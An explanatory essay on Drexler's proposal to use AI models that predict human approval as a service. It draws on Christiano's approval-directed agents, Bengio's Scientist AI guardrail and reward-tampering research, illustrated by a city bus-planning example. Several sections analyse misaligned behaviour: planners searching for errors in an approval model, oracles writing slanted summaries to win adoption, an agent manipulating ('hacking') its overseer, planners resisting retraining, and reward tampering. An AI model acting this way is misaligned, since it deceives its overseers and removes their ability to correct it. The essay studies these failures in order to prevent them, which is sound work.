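# Models that predict human approval as a separate service in comprehensive AI services

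## What a service, an external goal and an approval model are

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) describes advanced artificial intelligence as a large, growing set of task-focused services, some of which build new services. K. Eric Drexler proposed it in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, as an alternative to the more familiar picture of a single machine mind with its own goals. He also suggested that one service could predict what people would approve or disapprove of, and that other services would consult it when people cannot direct every step themselves. Researchers disagree about whether this arrangement leaves the choice of goals with people or whether the combined system ends up pursuing its own stand-in for their approval.

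### Services

A service is an AI system that delivers a bounded result for a given task, with bounded resources and time. Drexler's standard example is machine translation, in which the system takes text in one language, produces text in another, and then stops. Translating chemistry textbooks well requires knowing chemistry, and translating novels well requires knowing a lot about history and human motives. In a 2018 talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler says that a translator that knew everything about the world would still be, mathematically, a function from character strings to character strings. It would use all that knowledge for translation. Developers can build such a system without a formal definition of translation, because they specify the task by supplying example texts, a measure of quality and a limit on computing time.

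The alternative to comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent, a single system that has every ability itself, rewrites itself to become more capable, and pursues goals in the world. In CAIS, the collection of services as a whole is general. When someone needs a new capability, development services build it, test it and deliver a stable product. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar et al., 2019) describes a typical division of labor, in which one service provides a model of the world, another plans, and a third makes the decision. Together the services can be very competent, even though each has limited resources and only a short-term goal.

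CAIS allows for agents. A self-driving car plans and acts, but it still counts as a service because its task is bounded. Drexler concedes that no clear boundary separates safe services from unsafe AGI agents, and a service that makes plans for the world is closer to an unsafe agent than a translator is.

### Where goals come from, and why attention runs short

A service does not choose its own goal, just as a translator does not choose which book to translate, but for most services the choice is much harder than picking a book. For example, a service that plans a city's bus routes can produce a network and a timetable from a street map, ridership counts and a budget, but it cannot work out from those data what the buses are for. With a fixed budget, an agency can concentrate service where the most people will ride or spread it thinly so that nearly everyone has some, and more of one means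 less of the other. Human Transit's *Basics*, an explainer by a transit-planning firm, suggests that an agency might commit 60 percent of its service to ridership and 40 percent to coverage, but adds that there is "no technical answer" to what the split should be. Walker, in *Purpose-driven public transport*, calls this the kind of value judgment that elected officials are paid to make.

So the city council has to make it. The council is then the principal, the person or group on whose behalf a system acts, and the route-planning service is a planner, any service that proposes actions or plans. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's more recent restatement of his position, separates these roles in the same way. Competing models generate plans, people choose among the plans with AI advice, and bounded services carry out the chosen plan.

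The 60/40 split still leaves thousands of smaller choices, such as whether the number 9 should stop at the clinic door or around the corner, and whether the last Sunday bus can be cut. The council could demand a vote on each one, but it would soon stop reading the proposals.

Programming tools already show the effect. Claude Code, an Anthropic product in which an AI system writes and runs software, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the prompts probably concern harmless steps, so that figure alone proves little. But users reject 39% of the tool's plans, which suggests that they do read some things. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one planted dangerous command, the testers blocked about 17% of the commands that came early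 in a session and about 5% of those after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this decline "approval fatigue". Real users may do somewhat better, since the testers were not guarding their own code and Anthropic published the numbers to justify removing most of the prompts.

### The approval model

An approval model is a learned model that takes a described action, plan or event and predicts whether people would approve of it. In Drexler's talk, the model predicts whether people would care at all and, if so, whether they would broadly agree that the result is good, broadly agree that it is bad, or disagree with each other. For "repaint the bus shelters" the right prediction is probably indifference. For "drop the only route to the hospital" it is broad disapproval, and for "replace the parking on Main Street with a bus lane" it is disagreement.

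The training data could come from news, novels, advice columns, sitcoms, court records, works of moral philosophy and almost any other source. Drexler cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that nearly everything people have written is about people doing things and other people having opinions about it. Developers could then invite the public to find strange hypothetical cases that the model gets wrong, and train it on those.

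An approval model predicts how people would react to events, but another service has to predict the events themselves. For example, a traffic simulation might work out that a new timetable leaves night-shift nurses with no ride home. If the description given to the approval model omits the nurses, the model scores the plan as if they had a ride home. Drexler accepts that predicted approval may work well for consequences a planner foresees and intends, but miss those that nobody predicted.

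The word "approval" also covers at least three things that a model might predict: that a person will click "yes", that an informed person would endorse the action, or that people in general find it acceptable. In the bus city, the three can easily differ. A tired official clicks "yes" to a list of two hundred stop closures, but would strike one stop from the list on learning that it serves a dialysis clinic. People in general might find it acceptable to close another little-used stop, although this council promised the neighborhood that it would stay open.

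The choice of target matters because the data for each differ greatly in quality and in how easy they are to collect. Clicks are easy to collect, but they are almost useless as evidence of judgment when people give them by reflex. A model that answered "yes" to every Claude Code permission prompt would match users' clicks 97% of the time. A principal would usually want a model to predict considered endorsement, but collecting examples of it takes informed people and a lot of their time. The books and court records on Drexler's list are mainly evidence of general acceptability, which is not specific to any principal. Drexler notes that a broad model would have to represent the diversity of people's preferences and also their approval or disapproval of one another's preferences.

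### Five ways to use one

Let x be a proposal as someone describes it to the model, A(x) the real approval x would get, in whichever sense the designers intend, and M(x) the model's prediction of A(x). Both A(x) and M(x) are on a scale from 0 to 1.

The mildest use of the approval model is to fill in gaps in a request before any plan exists. Suppose an official asks for a network with a 60/40 split but says nothing about wheelchair ramps, school closing times or buses idling under bedroom windows. The model can add what people would want but not think to mention, serving as a prior, a starting assumption that later information may override. Drexler expects such priors to supply both default features and limits on side effects. The official can read the completed specification and cross things out before the planner starts work.

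Once the planner has produced a set of drafts, X, the model can act as a filter, which rejects proposals that score below a threshold t. The filter keeps each x in X for which

M(x) ≥ t

and discards the rest. It leaves open which of the surviving drafts to adopt. The council can choose, or the planner can pick the survivor that does best on its own objective, such as ridership per dollar.

Ranking uses the same scores to make the choice outright. It picks the highest-scoring proposal:

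x* = argmax M(x), over all x in X

where "argmax" means the x at which M(x) is largest. With ten drafts this is a modest request. With ten million, x* is the one draft in ten million that scores highest, and it may hold that place because the model misjudged it. A filter runs into a version of the same trouble if the planner keeps revising a rejected draft until it clears t.

An approval model can also signal when to ask a person. Drexler reasons that an imperfect model of approval should contain a more reliable model of concern. Predicting that parents will care about a change to the school route is easier than predicting which side they will take. So when predicted concern is high and the prediction of approval is uncertain, the planner stops and asks the council, but it settles the color of the shelters without asking. People still decide the questions put to them, but nothing prompts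 them to check a prediction that is confident and wrong.

The approval model can also supply the reward in training. Developers let the planner produce many networks, score each one with M, and adjust the planner's parameters so that high-scoring networks become more likely. Everitt and colleagues describe the general method, reward modeling, in which a system learns a model of reward from human feedback, such as preferences or demonstrations, and acts to increase the reward that model assigns. Reinforcement learning from human preferences, a standard way to train language models, works like this. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the trained system then maximizes a model of human judgment and not the judgment itself. Training with M also leaves less for people to inspect than using M as a filter, which attaches a score to each plan that an auditor can check. After training, the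 errors in M remain as tendencies of the planner, even if nobody runs M again.

### When a goal is external

In this report, a goal is external if people set it and can change or withdraw it, and the system gains nothing by shaping their judgment.

The council set the 60/40 split itself, so the split plainly passes the test of who set the goal. Suppose, however, that the council asks only for "a network that residents will approve of" and lets the planner rank drafts by M(x). People have still set a goal, in words, but the model's scores now determine the balance between ridership and coverage, and no one chose that balance. Walker wants to prevent this in ordinary transit planning, so that officials strike the balance "consciously rather than inadvertently".

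Being able to change a goal means that changing it changes the plans. Suppose a newly elected council cares more about coverage, and an official enters the new percentages. If the filter was trained on residents' reactions under the old policy, it may keep rejecting the wide networks with infrequent service that the new council wants, and the buses would run as before.

The incentive to shape people's judgment can arise in the planner or in the approval model. If a planner's training rewards actual sign-offs, it can reward descriptions that bury the cuts in an appendix. An approval model's training can reward influence if developers score the model against reactions that its own predictions helped to cause. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that forecasts stock prices. If traders trust it enough, a forecast that a company's shares will be worthless can bankrupt the company,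 and the forecast is then scored as accurate. A published prediction that residents will hate a bus lane could similarly turn them against it. Developers can remove the incentive by collecting the training reactions independently of the predictions. For cases where they cannot, Everitt and colleagues describe the counterfactual oracle, which is scored as if nobody had read its answer. Predictions may still sway people under either arrangement, but training no longer favors the ones that do.

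### Proxies and Goodhart's law

M(x) is a proxy for A(x), a measurable stand-in for what people want. Goodhart's law, named for the economist Charles Goodhart, says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, before 2007 some bus drivers in Santiago, Chile, earned a fixed wage and others earned a sum per passenger, a reasonable proxy for useful service. *The War for the Fare* (Johnson, Reiley and Muñoz, 2015) compared the two systems on similar routes and found that payment per passenger cut waiting times by 13% and raised accidents per kilometer by 67%. Paying per passenger gave the city some of what it wanted, but partly through dangerous driving that the fare count did not measure. Over-optimization means selecting so hard for a proxy score that the score keeps rising while the real value stalls or falls. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026),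 a textbook, notes that this occurs both when developers train a system against a learned reward and when they only rank outputs, generating many and keeping the top scorer. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that over-optimization is not inevitable and that how much harm it does depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors.

### Four views

Drexler holds that predicting approval is a bounded task, much like translation, so a service can do it for planners while people still choose the goals. A related view starts from AI researcher Paul Christiano's approval-directed agent, which at each step takes the action its overseer would rate highest. On this view, acting on predicted approval differs from scheming to obtain approval. Critics who stress Goodhart's law reply that a planner and an approval model together form a search for high values of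 M(x), whatever each part does alone, and that the search will find the places where M(x) and A(x) differ. Others object that even a perfect prediction is not authorization, which is permission a person has actually given. When a model forecasts that the council would vote yes, the council has not yet voted.

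## Drexler's case that a predictive service leaves goals with people

Drexler's simplest example is a self-driving car that uses one service to predict outcomes and an approval model to predict how people would judge them. When choosing maneuvers, the car takes account of what people would think of, for example, squeezing past a school bus to save ten seconds. Better predictions improve the driving, but the passenger still chooses the destination. Drexler thinks the same division can hold for much larger jobs, including medical research and military planning.

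Drexler also expects good approval models to exist before anyone builds very powerful agents. Stuart Russell's point about the written record was that machines can learn by reading as well as by watching, so a developer doesn't have to use a robot to provoke people and record their reactions. In the 2018 talk, Drexler adds that somebody will pay for such predictions anyway, to sell products or sway voters. When he presented the idea at DeepMind, its co-founder Shane Legg remarked that the usual disaster stories rest on the assumption of "superintelligence without common sense".

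Books and films record reactions to things that have happened or that writers have imagined, but a planner may propose something that nobody has written about. Drexler's crowd-sourced challenges to "fool the AI" would fill part of that gap, though they cover only what people can think up and may miss some of what a planner would find.

### Why a predictor need not become an agent

The fear that a very capable predictor would acquire aims of its own draws on two pieces of theory. One is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected-utility theorem, which shows that if an agent's choices meet certain consistency conditions, the agent chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of some function, called its utility function. Drexler replies that these conditions are so easy to meet that meeting them doesn't imply an AI will push the world toward whatever its utility function ranks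 highest. A system that never acts meets them, and so does one that acts only once, because neither ever makes two choices that conflict.

The other is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, noted in conversation around 1990 that turning every accessible resource into chess-playing machinery would serve even the narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess. Drexler accepts this but attributes the problem to the goal, which sets no limit on resources or time. A request to predict what residents would think of one bus route, using two seconds of computing time, limits both, and a predictor that used those two seconds to seek more computers would make worse predictions.

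I think this part of the case is sound as far as it goes.

Drexler's argument shows that a model can predict approval well without having goals, but it leaves open whether training will produce such a model. Developers adjust a network until its answers score well, and they can inspect the answers more easily than the process that produces them. Drexler calls the unintended emergence of agent-like behavior "a real concern".

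Drexler's safeguard is to separate building the model from using it. Developers train a version, test it, freeze it and release it. The released model answers queries but learns nothing from them, so it cannot drift toward the answers people like best. This protection against feedback loops is incomplete, because Drexler also wants developers to gather feedback from systems in use and build it into upgrades. If developers train next year's model on residents' reactions to this year's bus predictions, the loop returns, but it runs once a year. A slow loop is still much safer than a fast one, because people can test each version before they release it.

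Drexler thinks a service can refer uncertain cases to a person without asking many questions, because one answer can serve many cases. A council's ruling on one clinic stop can inform predictions about every other clinic stop, including those in other cities that use the same service. The drawback is that one council's ruling can influence the predictions made for another.

Drexler argues that a collection of individually harmless services need not behave like one large agent, since there is no standard way to add up the utilities of separate agents, and a group of rational agents may have no utility function at all. For example, suppose three critics rank a red, a green and a blue bus network. One prefers red to green to blue, another green to blue to red, and another blue to red to green. By majority vote, red beats green, green beats blue and blue beats red, so no utility function fits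 the group's choices, even though each critic is consistent.

Drexler also doubts that services would collude against their users. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that interact repeatedly and can observe each other's actions. Designers can make it harder by using many dissimilar systems, assigning some to find faults in the others, and keeping no memory between queries. An approval model with fixed parameters cannot collude with a planner, but both can make the same mistake. If both learned from the same text that nobody minds losing a Sunday bus, the planner will propose cutting the bus and the approval model will predict that people approve.

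These arguments show only what a system of services can be like. A planner that sends every draft to one approval model and adopts the one that scores highest is maximizing a single function, M(x), no matter how many services helped write the drafts.

### A terminal and a cancer cure

Engineering design is Drexler's most detailed example of a planning task. Suppose the city in the bus example wants a new terminal. A conversational service talks with officials about what they need, and another service turns the conversation into technical specifications. The design process then generates layouts, simulates them, scores them against the objectives and constraints, and repeats the cycle. Designs that pass screening and compare well with the alternatives may then be built.

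The approval model adds default features such as toilets and shade, and suggests questions to ask the officials. It also helps rule out layouts with unwelcome side effects, such as diesel fumes in a school playground. Drexler would also have AI services report the remaining risks to users and regulators, and monitor the terminal after it opens.

Officials still decide whether they want a terminal and which design to build. But the scoring loop may run thousands of times before they see any designs, and each run is another chance for the design service to produce a layout that the approval model overrates. The more screening the model does, the more the officials' choice depends on the model's accuracy.

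Drexler's biomedical example begins with a warning from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. A superintelligent system told to cure cancer, without an adequate account of what else people care about, might steal resources or kidnap people as test subjects. An approval model is well suited to catching such a plan. The kidnapping is a deliberate step, so it appears in the plan, and almost everything written about kidnapping would lead the model to predict disapproval. A drug whose harm appears only after ten years is much harder to catch, because the harm is missing from the description that the model evaluates.

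Drexler's main answer to Soares, however, is to avoid giving any one system the task "cure cancer". Different services can do the many jobs in biomedical research, including running experiments, modeling cells, allocating money and treating patients. Patients, physicians, regulators and legislatures already have a say, often by law. The approval model can then have the more modest job of helping reviewers rather than screening plans. One service describes a research proposal in terms of its likely consequences for people, and a model of human concerns picks out the parts that most need a reviewer's attention.

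Using the model to direct a reviewer's attention is safer than using it inside the terminal's design loop. If the model wastes that attention or points it at the wrong page, the reviewer can still read the rest of the proposal, whereas people may never see a layout that the model discards in the design loop.

### Advice that gains nothing from manipulation

A planner could leave every decision to people and still steer them by the way it presents the options. Drexler discusses this problem in terms of oracles, AI systems that answer questions and give advice but do not act themselves. Because an oracle affects the world only through what its clients do, developers who optimize it for good results also optimize it to get its advice accepted. It will then tend to skew its estimates of costs and risks to persuade hesitant clients.

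His remedy is to optimize advice for the results it would have *if* the client accepted it. Let V(x) be the value of plan x if the council adopts it, let p(x) be the probability that the council adopts it, and let rejection be worth 0. An oracle optimized for results recommends the plan with the highest

p(x) × V(x)

while an oracle optimized conditionally recommends the plan with the highest V(x). Suppose the oracle can recommend plan A or plan B, and can also write a slanted summary of plan A that hides its drawbacks.

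| Advice | Value if the council adopts it, V | Chance of adoption, p | p × V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Plan B | 8 | 0.9 | 7.2 |
| Plan A, slanted summary | 10 | 0.95 | 9.5 |

With honest summaries, optimizing for results picks B and optimizing conditionally picks A. Picking B is no cause for concern, since it is often sensible to offer a council something it will pass. The problem is that the slanted summary raises the expected result to 9.5, so optimizing for results favors it over both honest proposals. For the conditional oracle, plan A is worth 10 whichever summary the council reads, so there is nothing to gain from slanting it.

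The argument depends on how developers measure V(x). Suppose plan C is worth 12 in a year of strong tax revenue and 4 in a weak year. If the two are equally likely, C is worth 8 on average. But if the council would accept C only in a strong year, C is worth 12 whenever it is accepted, so it appears better than A. An oracle that developers score only on accepted plans could raise its score by wording its advice so that only clients with good prospects take it. Developers can prevent this by estimating what each plan would be worth if a coin toss decided whether to adopt it, which gives C a value of 8. They have to do this deliberately, because records of real results cover only plans that somebody chose to adopt.

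Drexler would rather have an oracle offer several options than a single plan. Each should be Pareto-optimal, which means that no other available option is better in one respect without being worse in another. In the talk, Drexler imagines a commander who asks for plans with different trade-offs between damage to enemy forces, civilian deaths and international opinion. Such people, he says, "don't want a system guessing what they want". This sharply limits the role of approval models. On this view, a model can be used to predict that the council would like shade at the terminal, but not to predict how the council would divide service between ridership and coverage.

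### How an approval model brings acceptance back in

Conditional advice leaves out p(x), the probability that the council will approve x, but an approval model M can estimate it. A planner that multiplies that estimate, M(x), by V(x) is optimizing for results again.

The problem remains even if the model is used only as a filter. A filter with a threshold of 0.6 passes plan B but discards plan A, which has a 0.5 chance of acceptance, so the council never sees the plan that would do the most good if adopted. Although nobody has misled the council, a forecast of its decision has replaced part of the decision.

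The conflict eases if M predicts something other than a yes vote. In Drexler's scheme, the approval model judges outcomes. If a service independent of the planner describes the outcome, the planner cannot raise the score by slanting its own summary. And if M predicts what well-informed people would endorse, its score is evidence about V(x), the worth of the plan, which is a good reason to use it in conditional advice.

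In practice, it will be hard to separate predictions of what people endorse from predictions of what they fall for, because a model learns both from the same novels and court records. A planner with unrestricted access to the model could query it for either, so developers would have to control which queries the planner can make. They could also list the rejected plans with their scores, so that the council could still choose plan A after seeing that the model had predicted a refusal.

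### What Drexler concedes

People can say fairly easily what they want from a self-driving car. Drexler concedes that criteria for approval may be intractable for tasks with broad effects on society, and that the classic problems of aligning AI with human values return there. He hopes that approval models would still rule out the worst misreadings of a request. But people can check the fewest steps themselves in these broad tasks, so planners would depend most on the approval model for the tasks in which it is least reliable.

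Drexler expects senior decision makers to keep the strategic choices anyway. People will let machines act in missile defense and financial trading, where speed matters, but strategy usually leaves time to think, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. This argument is persuasive when a decision is recognizably strategic, but many strategic decisions are made through a series of smaller ones. A service that moves one transit stop to save forty seconds has made a small tactical decision, but after a thousand of them the network may have shifted from coverage toward ridership without a council vote.

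Drexler worries more about competition. If developers succeed by selling advice that people like, the market will favor appealing advice over good advice, just as it already favors news that spreads, true or not, and food that stimulates appetite, healthy or not. He cites XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training objectives included making conversations last as long as possible. The table shows how the same thing could happen in the bus city, where officials who compare two advisory services by how often the council took their advice will buy the one that writes slanted summaries. Conditional optimization removes an oracle's incentive to manipulate, but it doesn't give vendors a reason to sell oracles that use it.

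### From approval models to open agencies

Drexler's workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), list approval modeling as one of seven features of AI services that could help with safety, alongside competition between systems and the use of critics. In the report, he also suggests that approval models could give Paul Christiano's approval-directed agents a starting point in unfamiliar situations.

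By 2023 Drexler thought that large language models, which learn to predict text, had in effect provided the approval model. A system trying to serve people can consult a language model and learn that people would object to being made happy by forced brain surgery. He also thought that language models had made general agents easier to build than he had expected, and that somebody would probably build them.

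That year Drexler proposed the open agency model, which had the same division of roles that *Framework for a Hypercapable World* later used. People give the planning models goals as prompts, and independent critics help people compare the plans. He argues that a single agent with its own goal might resist attempts to change that goal, whereas a model that receives its goal as a prompt will plan for a different goal when someone changes the prompt. This fits the test for an external goal quite well, at least for the planning models.

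In the open agency model, critics evaluate plans, and there is no separate approval predictor. Drexler adds that separate roles do not require separate abilities, so large general models could fill any or all of the roles. If one model both writes and criticizes a plan, the same mistake can appear in both the plan and the criticism. Drexler and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, have also disagreed about how far services would remain separate. Drexler accepts that a language model without goals can simulate characters who have them, and that a simulated agent can act as a real one. Some such characters have threatened people they took for enemies. This weakens the inference from "it only predicts" to "it is not an agent", because a text predictor can produce an agent's behavior by predicting it.

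Drexler's later essays rely less on any component being trustworthy. He published one of them, "AI Safety Without Trusting AI", in *AI Prospects* in January 2025. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* develops the idea, arguing that results become trustworthy because competitors, critics and monitors check one another, and "no component is critical". By that standard, a single approval model that every planner must satisfy would be a design flaw. A system could instead consult several models from different developers and ask a person when they disagree.

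### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has taken the opposite route and tried to build a predictor that is itself trustworthy. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Bengio explains in *Introducing LawZero* that he did so because of evidence that leading models had begun to deceive people and act to preserve themselves. LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a predictor that other systems could use as a guardrail.

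In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) formally argue for the safety of Scientist AI. They attribute the danger to two current training practices, both of which Scientist AI would change. Models learn to imitate human writing, and may acquire human drives in the process. Developers then reward them for answers that evaluators like.

Before training, a processing step distinguishes a fact from someone's assertion of it. If a newspaper article says the new bus lane is popular, the step records that a certain writer claimed this on a certain date. The predictor then has to explain why the writer made the claim, and the lane's popularity is only one possible explanation. Training pushes the predictor toward the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach from given assumptions and all the data. A user can then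 ask whether the lane is popular without getting an imitation of what a journalist would write about it.

Bengio and colleagues' central requirement is consequence invariance, which means that the training process depends only on a fixed dataset and the starting assumptions, so nothing that happens after a prediction is issued can affect it. This turns Drexler's separation between development and use into a strict rule. Freezing a model stops it from learning during use, but under consequence invariance developers also may not choose the next version based on how the last one's predictions turned out in the world. For example, a yearly upgrade that rewarded predictions for pleasing residents would break the rule.

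When Scientist AI serves as a guardrail, it estimates the probability of a specified harm, H, if the system goes ahead and if it holds back. The system withholds its answer or action when

log [odds of H if it goes ahead ÷ odds of H if it holds back] > α

where α is a threshold that the designers set. If going ahead raises the odds of harm from 1 to 1,000 to 1 to 100, the ratio is 10 and its natural logarithm is about 2.3, so a threshold of 2 would block the action.

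Bengio and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that remains dangerous behind this guardrail. To cause a disaster, the predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries. For example, if a disaster required twenty errors in the same direction, and each had an independent one-in-ten chance, the chance of all twenty occurring would be one in 10²⁰. Real errors are not independent, so Bengio and colleagues have to assume limits on how far training can concentrate errors by accident. They do not need to assume that the predictor is well-meaning, because nothing in training rewards it for bringing about one outcome over another.

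Scientist AI predicts harm, which people have to define, rather than approval, and its designers regard the pursuit of approval as part of the problem. It could still do an approval model's job by estimating the probability that "most residents would object to this timetable", as it would for any other statement about the world. It could do this without being rewarded for agreeing with the residents or pleasing the official who asked.

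As of late 2026 the predictor is still being built. Bengio and colleagues specify what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve, but they do not give a finished algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. Scientist AI could also arrive too late to matter, since the models it would guard are improving quickly and expensive to match. Bengio does not think a technical method is enough, either. He told Fortune (2026) that even a safe one could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", and LawZero has recruited a prominent board partly for that reason.

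The proof covers hidden aims in the predictor. It does not cover deliberate misuse, errors caused by too little data or computing power, or the safety of agents that developers build around the predictor. For a planner that consults a guardrail, the errors may be the most serious omission. Scattered errors do little damage when queries arrive more or less at random, but a planner that revises an action until the guardrail approves it is searching for those errors.

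## The case that acting on predicted approval differs from seeking approval

Paul Christiano accepts that a planner may be maximizing M(x), but argues that it can do so without any reason to change what people approve of. Suppose a bus planner's reward depends on how satisfied residents are next year. It could earn that reward by running better buses or by persuading residents to expect less. If developers instead score its plans by what residents think today, persuading them to expect less would not raise its score.

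### Hugh and Arthur

Christiano introduced approval-directed agents in 2014 using an imaginary human overseer, Hugh, and an AI system, Arthur. Before each action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate every option if he considered it at length, then takes the option with the highest estimate. Christiano suggests imagining that Hugh has a few hours to think, since much longer reflection might lead him to strange conclusions and would be harder to predict. Hugh doesn't have to rate the actions himself, so Arthur's estimate serves the same function as M(x).

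In chess, a goal-directed agent plays the moves most likely to win, whereas Arthur, an approval-directed agent, plays the moves that Hugh, his overseer, would think are good. Arthur therefore won't play a brilliant move if Hugh would miss its merits. Christiano accepts this limitation because he expects approval-directed agents to be easier to specify and to fail more gracefully. If Hugh is bored and rates actions carelessly, Arthur does careless work, and Hugh soon notices unless he has approved of hiding it. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake, because being corrected would stop it from reaching that goal.

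Arthur also needs only a crude understanding of Hugh to avoid the worst actions, since it is easy to learn that people dislike losing control. When that understanding is too crude to settle a question, consulting Hugh is itself an action he would rate highly.

Graceful failure still depends on how Hugh uses the scale. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing under the car, and also thinks Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives onto the bridge. A finer scale can fix this. If Hugh would give a needless detour 0.995, because it adds only a few minutes, the detour's expected rating rises to just over 0.995 and Arthur takes it. An approval model that predicts only "yes" or "no" has the same defect as the crude scale, because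 it gives a plan 0.99 whether the remaining 1% is a chance of some grumbling or of a fatal accident.

Arthur might also have internal goals. Predicting Hugh's ratings takes a lot of calculation, and a process that chooses calculations for their usefulness is already pursuing a goal. Christiano answers that these internal decisions can be approval-directed too, so that Arthur performs a calculation because Hugh would approve of performing it. The regress ends in ordinary code, which just executes the next instruction, such as moving data from one register to another.

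This idea applies to a planner that revises a rejected plan until it passes. A council would probably approve of "draft thirty networks and compare them" and disapprove of "reword the rejected networks until the score goes up". A planner that needs approval for its methods as well as its plans would therefore compare the thirty drafts but not reword the rejected ones. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objects that agents of this kind search for errors in their grader. Approval of outward actions alone would not answer that objection. Christiano has said his largest concern is whether approved low-level steps add up to approved behavior overall.

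### Present ratings and changed ratings

The difference between acting on approval and seeking it can be put in two short formulas. Let H be Hugh as he is now, let Hₐ be Hugh as he would be after action a, and let R(H, a) be the rating that H gives to a. An agent that seeks approval picks the action with the highest

R(Hₐ, a)

while an approval-directed agent picks the action with the highest

R(H, a)

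Christiano illustrates the difference with an action X that makes Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2. Another action, Y, has no effect on his ratings, and Hugh always rates it 0.1 above X. If X starts with a rating of 0.5, the ratings are as follows.

| | Rating of X | Rating of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh as he is now | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Hugh after X | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The approval seeker would get 0.7 by doing X and 0.6 by doing Y, so it does X. Arthur compares how the same Hugh would rate each action. Hugh rates Y higher in both rows, so Arthur does Y, whatever it believes about Hugh's future mood.

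This example is kind to Arthur, because X leaves Hugh's ranking of the two actions unchanged. In a comment thread, a critic asked about an argument that would scramble Hugh's values and make him give Arthur top marks. Christiano's reply covers a version in which Arthur predicts the ratings that Hugh will enter later, and it is less reassuring. Suppose Hugh would give "do nothing" 0.9 and "hack Hugh" 0.1, and a hacked Hugh would reverse those ratings. If p is Arthur's estimate of the chance that it will hack Hugh, then hacking has an expected rating of

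0.1 × (1 − p) + 0.9 × p

which is higher than the expected rating of doing nothing whenever p is above 0.5. An Arthur that expects to hack Hugh therefore does so, and the prediction comes true.

Christiano suggests defining approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action had not happened, so that the evaluator is H, unaffected by the action. He also suggests keeping each action too small to carry out a takeover on its own.

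Freezing an approval model helps separate acting on predicted approval from seeking it, since nothing the planner does can alter M's parameters. But a frozen model can still predict the judgments of people whom the plan has already influenced. If a package combines fewer buses with a publicity campaign, an accurate model may predict that residents will approve because it correctly predicts that the campaign will persuade them. The developers have to ask for a prediction of how residents would judge the whole package now, with the campaign described to them but before it has influenced them.

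### Easy and hard wireheading

In the 1950s, experimenters put electrodes into the pleasure centers of rats' brains, and the rats pressed a button for stimulation until they forgot to eat. AI researchers use the term "wireheading" for the corresponding behavior in machines, in which an agent gets reward by interfering with the source of the reward. Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, divides the problem into an easy part and a hard part.

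The easy problem concerns agents that predict the reward they will receive and try to increase it. Such an agent gains by taking over whatever supplies the reward. The remedy is for the agent to evaluate plans with its current utility function, which gives a poor score to a plan to rewrite the function so that it always returns the maximum. Demski calls agents built this way observation-utility agents.

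The hard problem arises when the function measures how much people like a plan. An agent can then score well by manipulating those people, without changing the function. Approval-directed agents extend the earlier remedy by scoring each action with a person's present judgment instead of the present function. The plan "brainwash Hugh" then gets a low score because Hugh has not yet been brainwashed.

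*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) works out what the remedy for the easy problem achieves. The paper calls this remedy current-reward-function optimization and illustrates it with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the function. The agent can also switch the rewards itself by visiting other squares. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent sets the rewards for both rocks and diamonds to 1, then collects everything.

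An agent that plans with its current reward function has no reason to use that trick, but its behavior depends on how it treats its later choices. If it accounts for how a correction would change them, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though its current function would govern all its later actions, it neither avoids the user nor touches the switches, and it receives the correction along the way and collects diamonds.

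Judging plans by the present standard removes one bad incentive but can create another. A bus planner might look ten years ahead and score everything with today's approval model. If it accounts for future retraining, it has an incentive to keep a newly elected council from retraining the model, because after retraining, next year's planner would build networks that today's model scores poorly. If it succeeded, the council would lose the ability to change the goal, which is part of what makes the goal external. A planner that doesn't account for retraining has no such incentive, although it may start projects that next year's planner abandons.

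These results rest on assumptions that a real approval model could easily violate. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's choices. If the city publishes the approval scores and residents react to them, the planner could gain by changing the model to influence residents.

Everitt and colleagues also describe designs that plan for corrections without resisting them. One agent treats people's reactions as evidence about fixed preferences, so its only reason to influence those reactions is to make them more informative. This is usually welcome, but it could include interrogating people against their will. Another uses the reward function that users would have ended up with if the agent had followed some harmless fixed policy. For the city's bus planner, this would mean predicting what residents would say if it had kept last year's timetable.

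Current-reward-function agents solve only the easy problem. Demski notes that approval-directed agents bring two new problems. Developers need a reason to trust the learned model of human evaluation, and approval-directed systems need to compete with systems that plan ahead.

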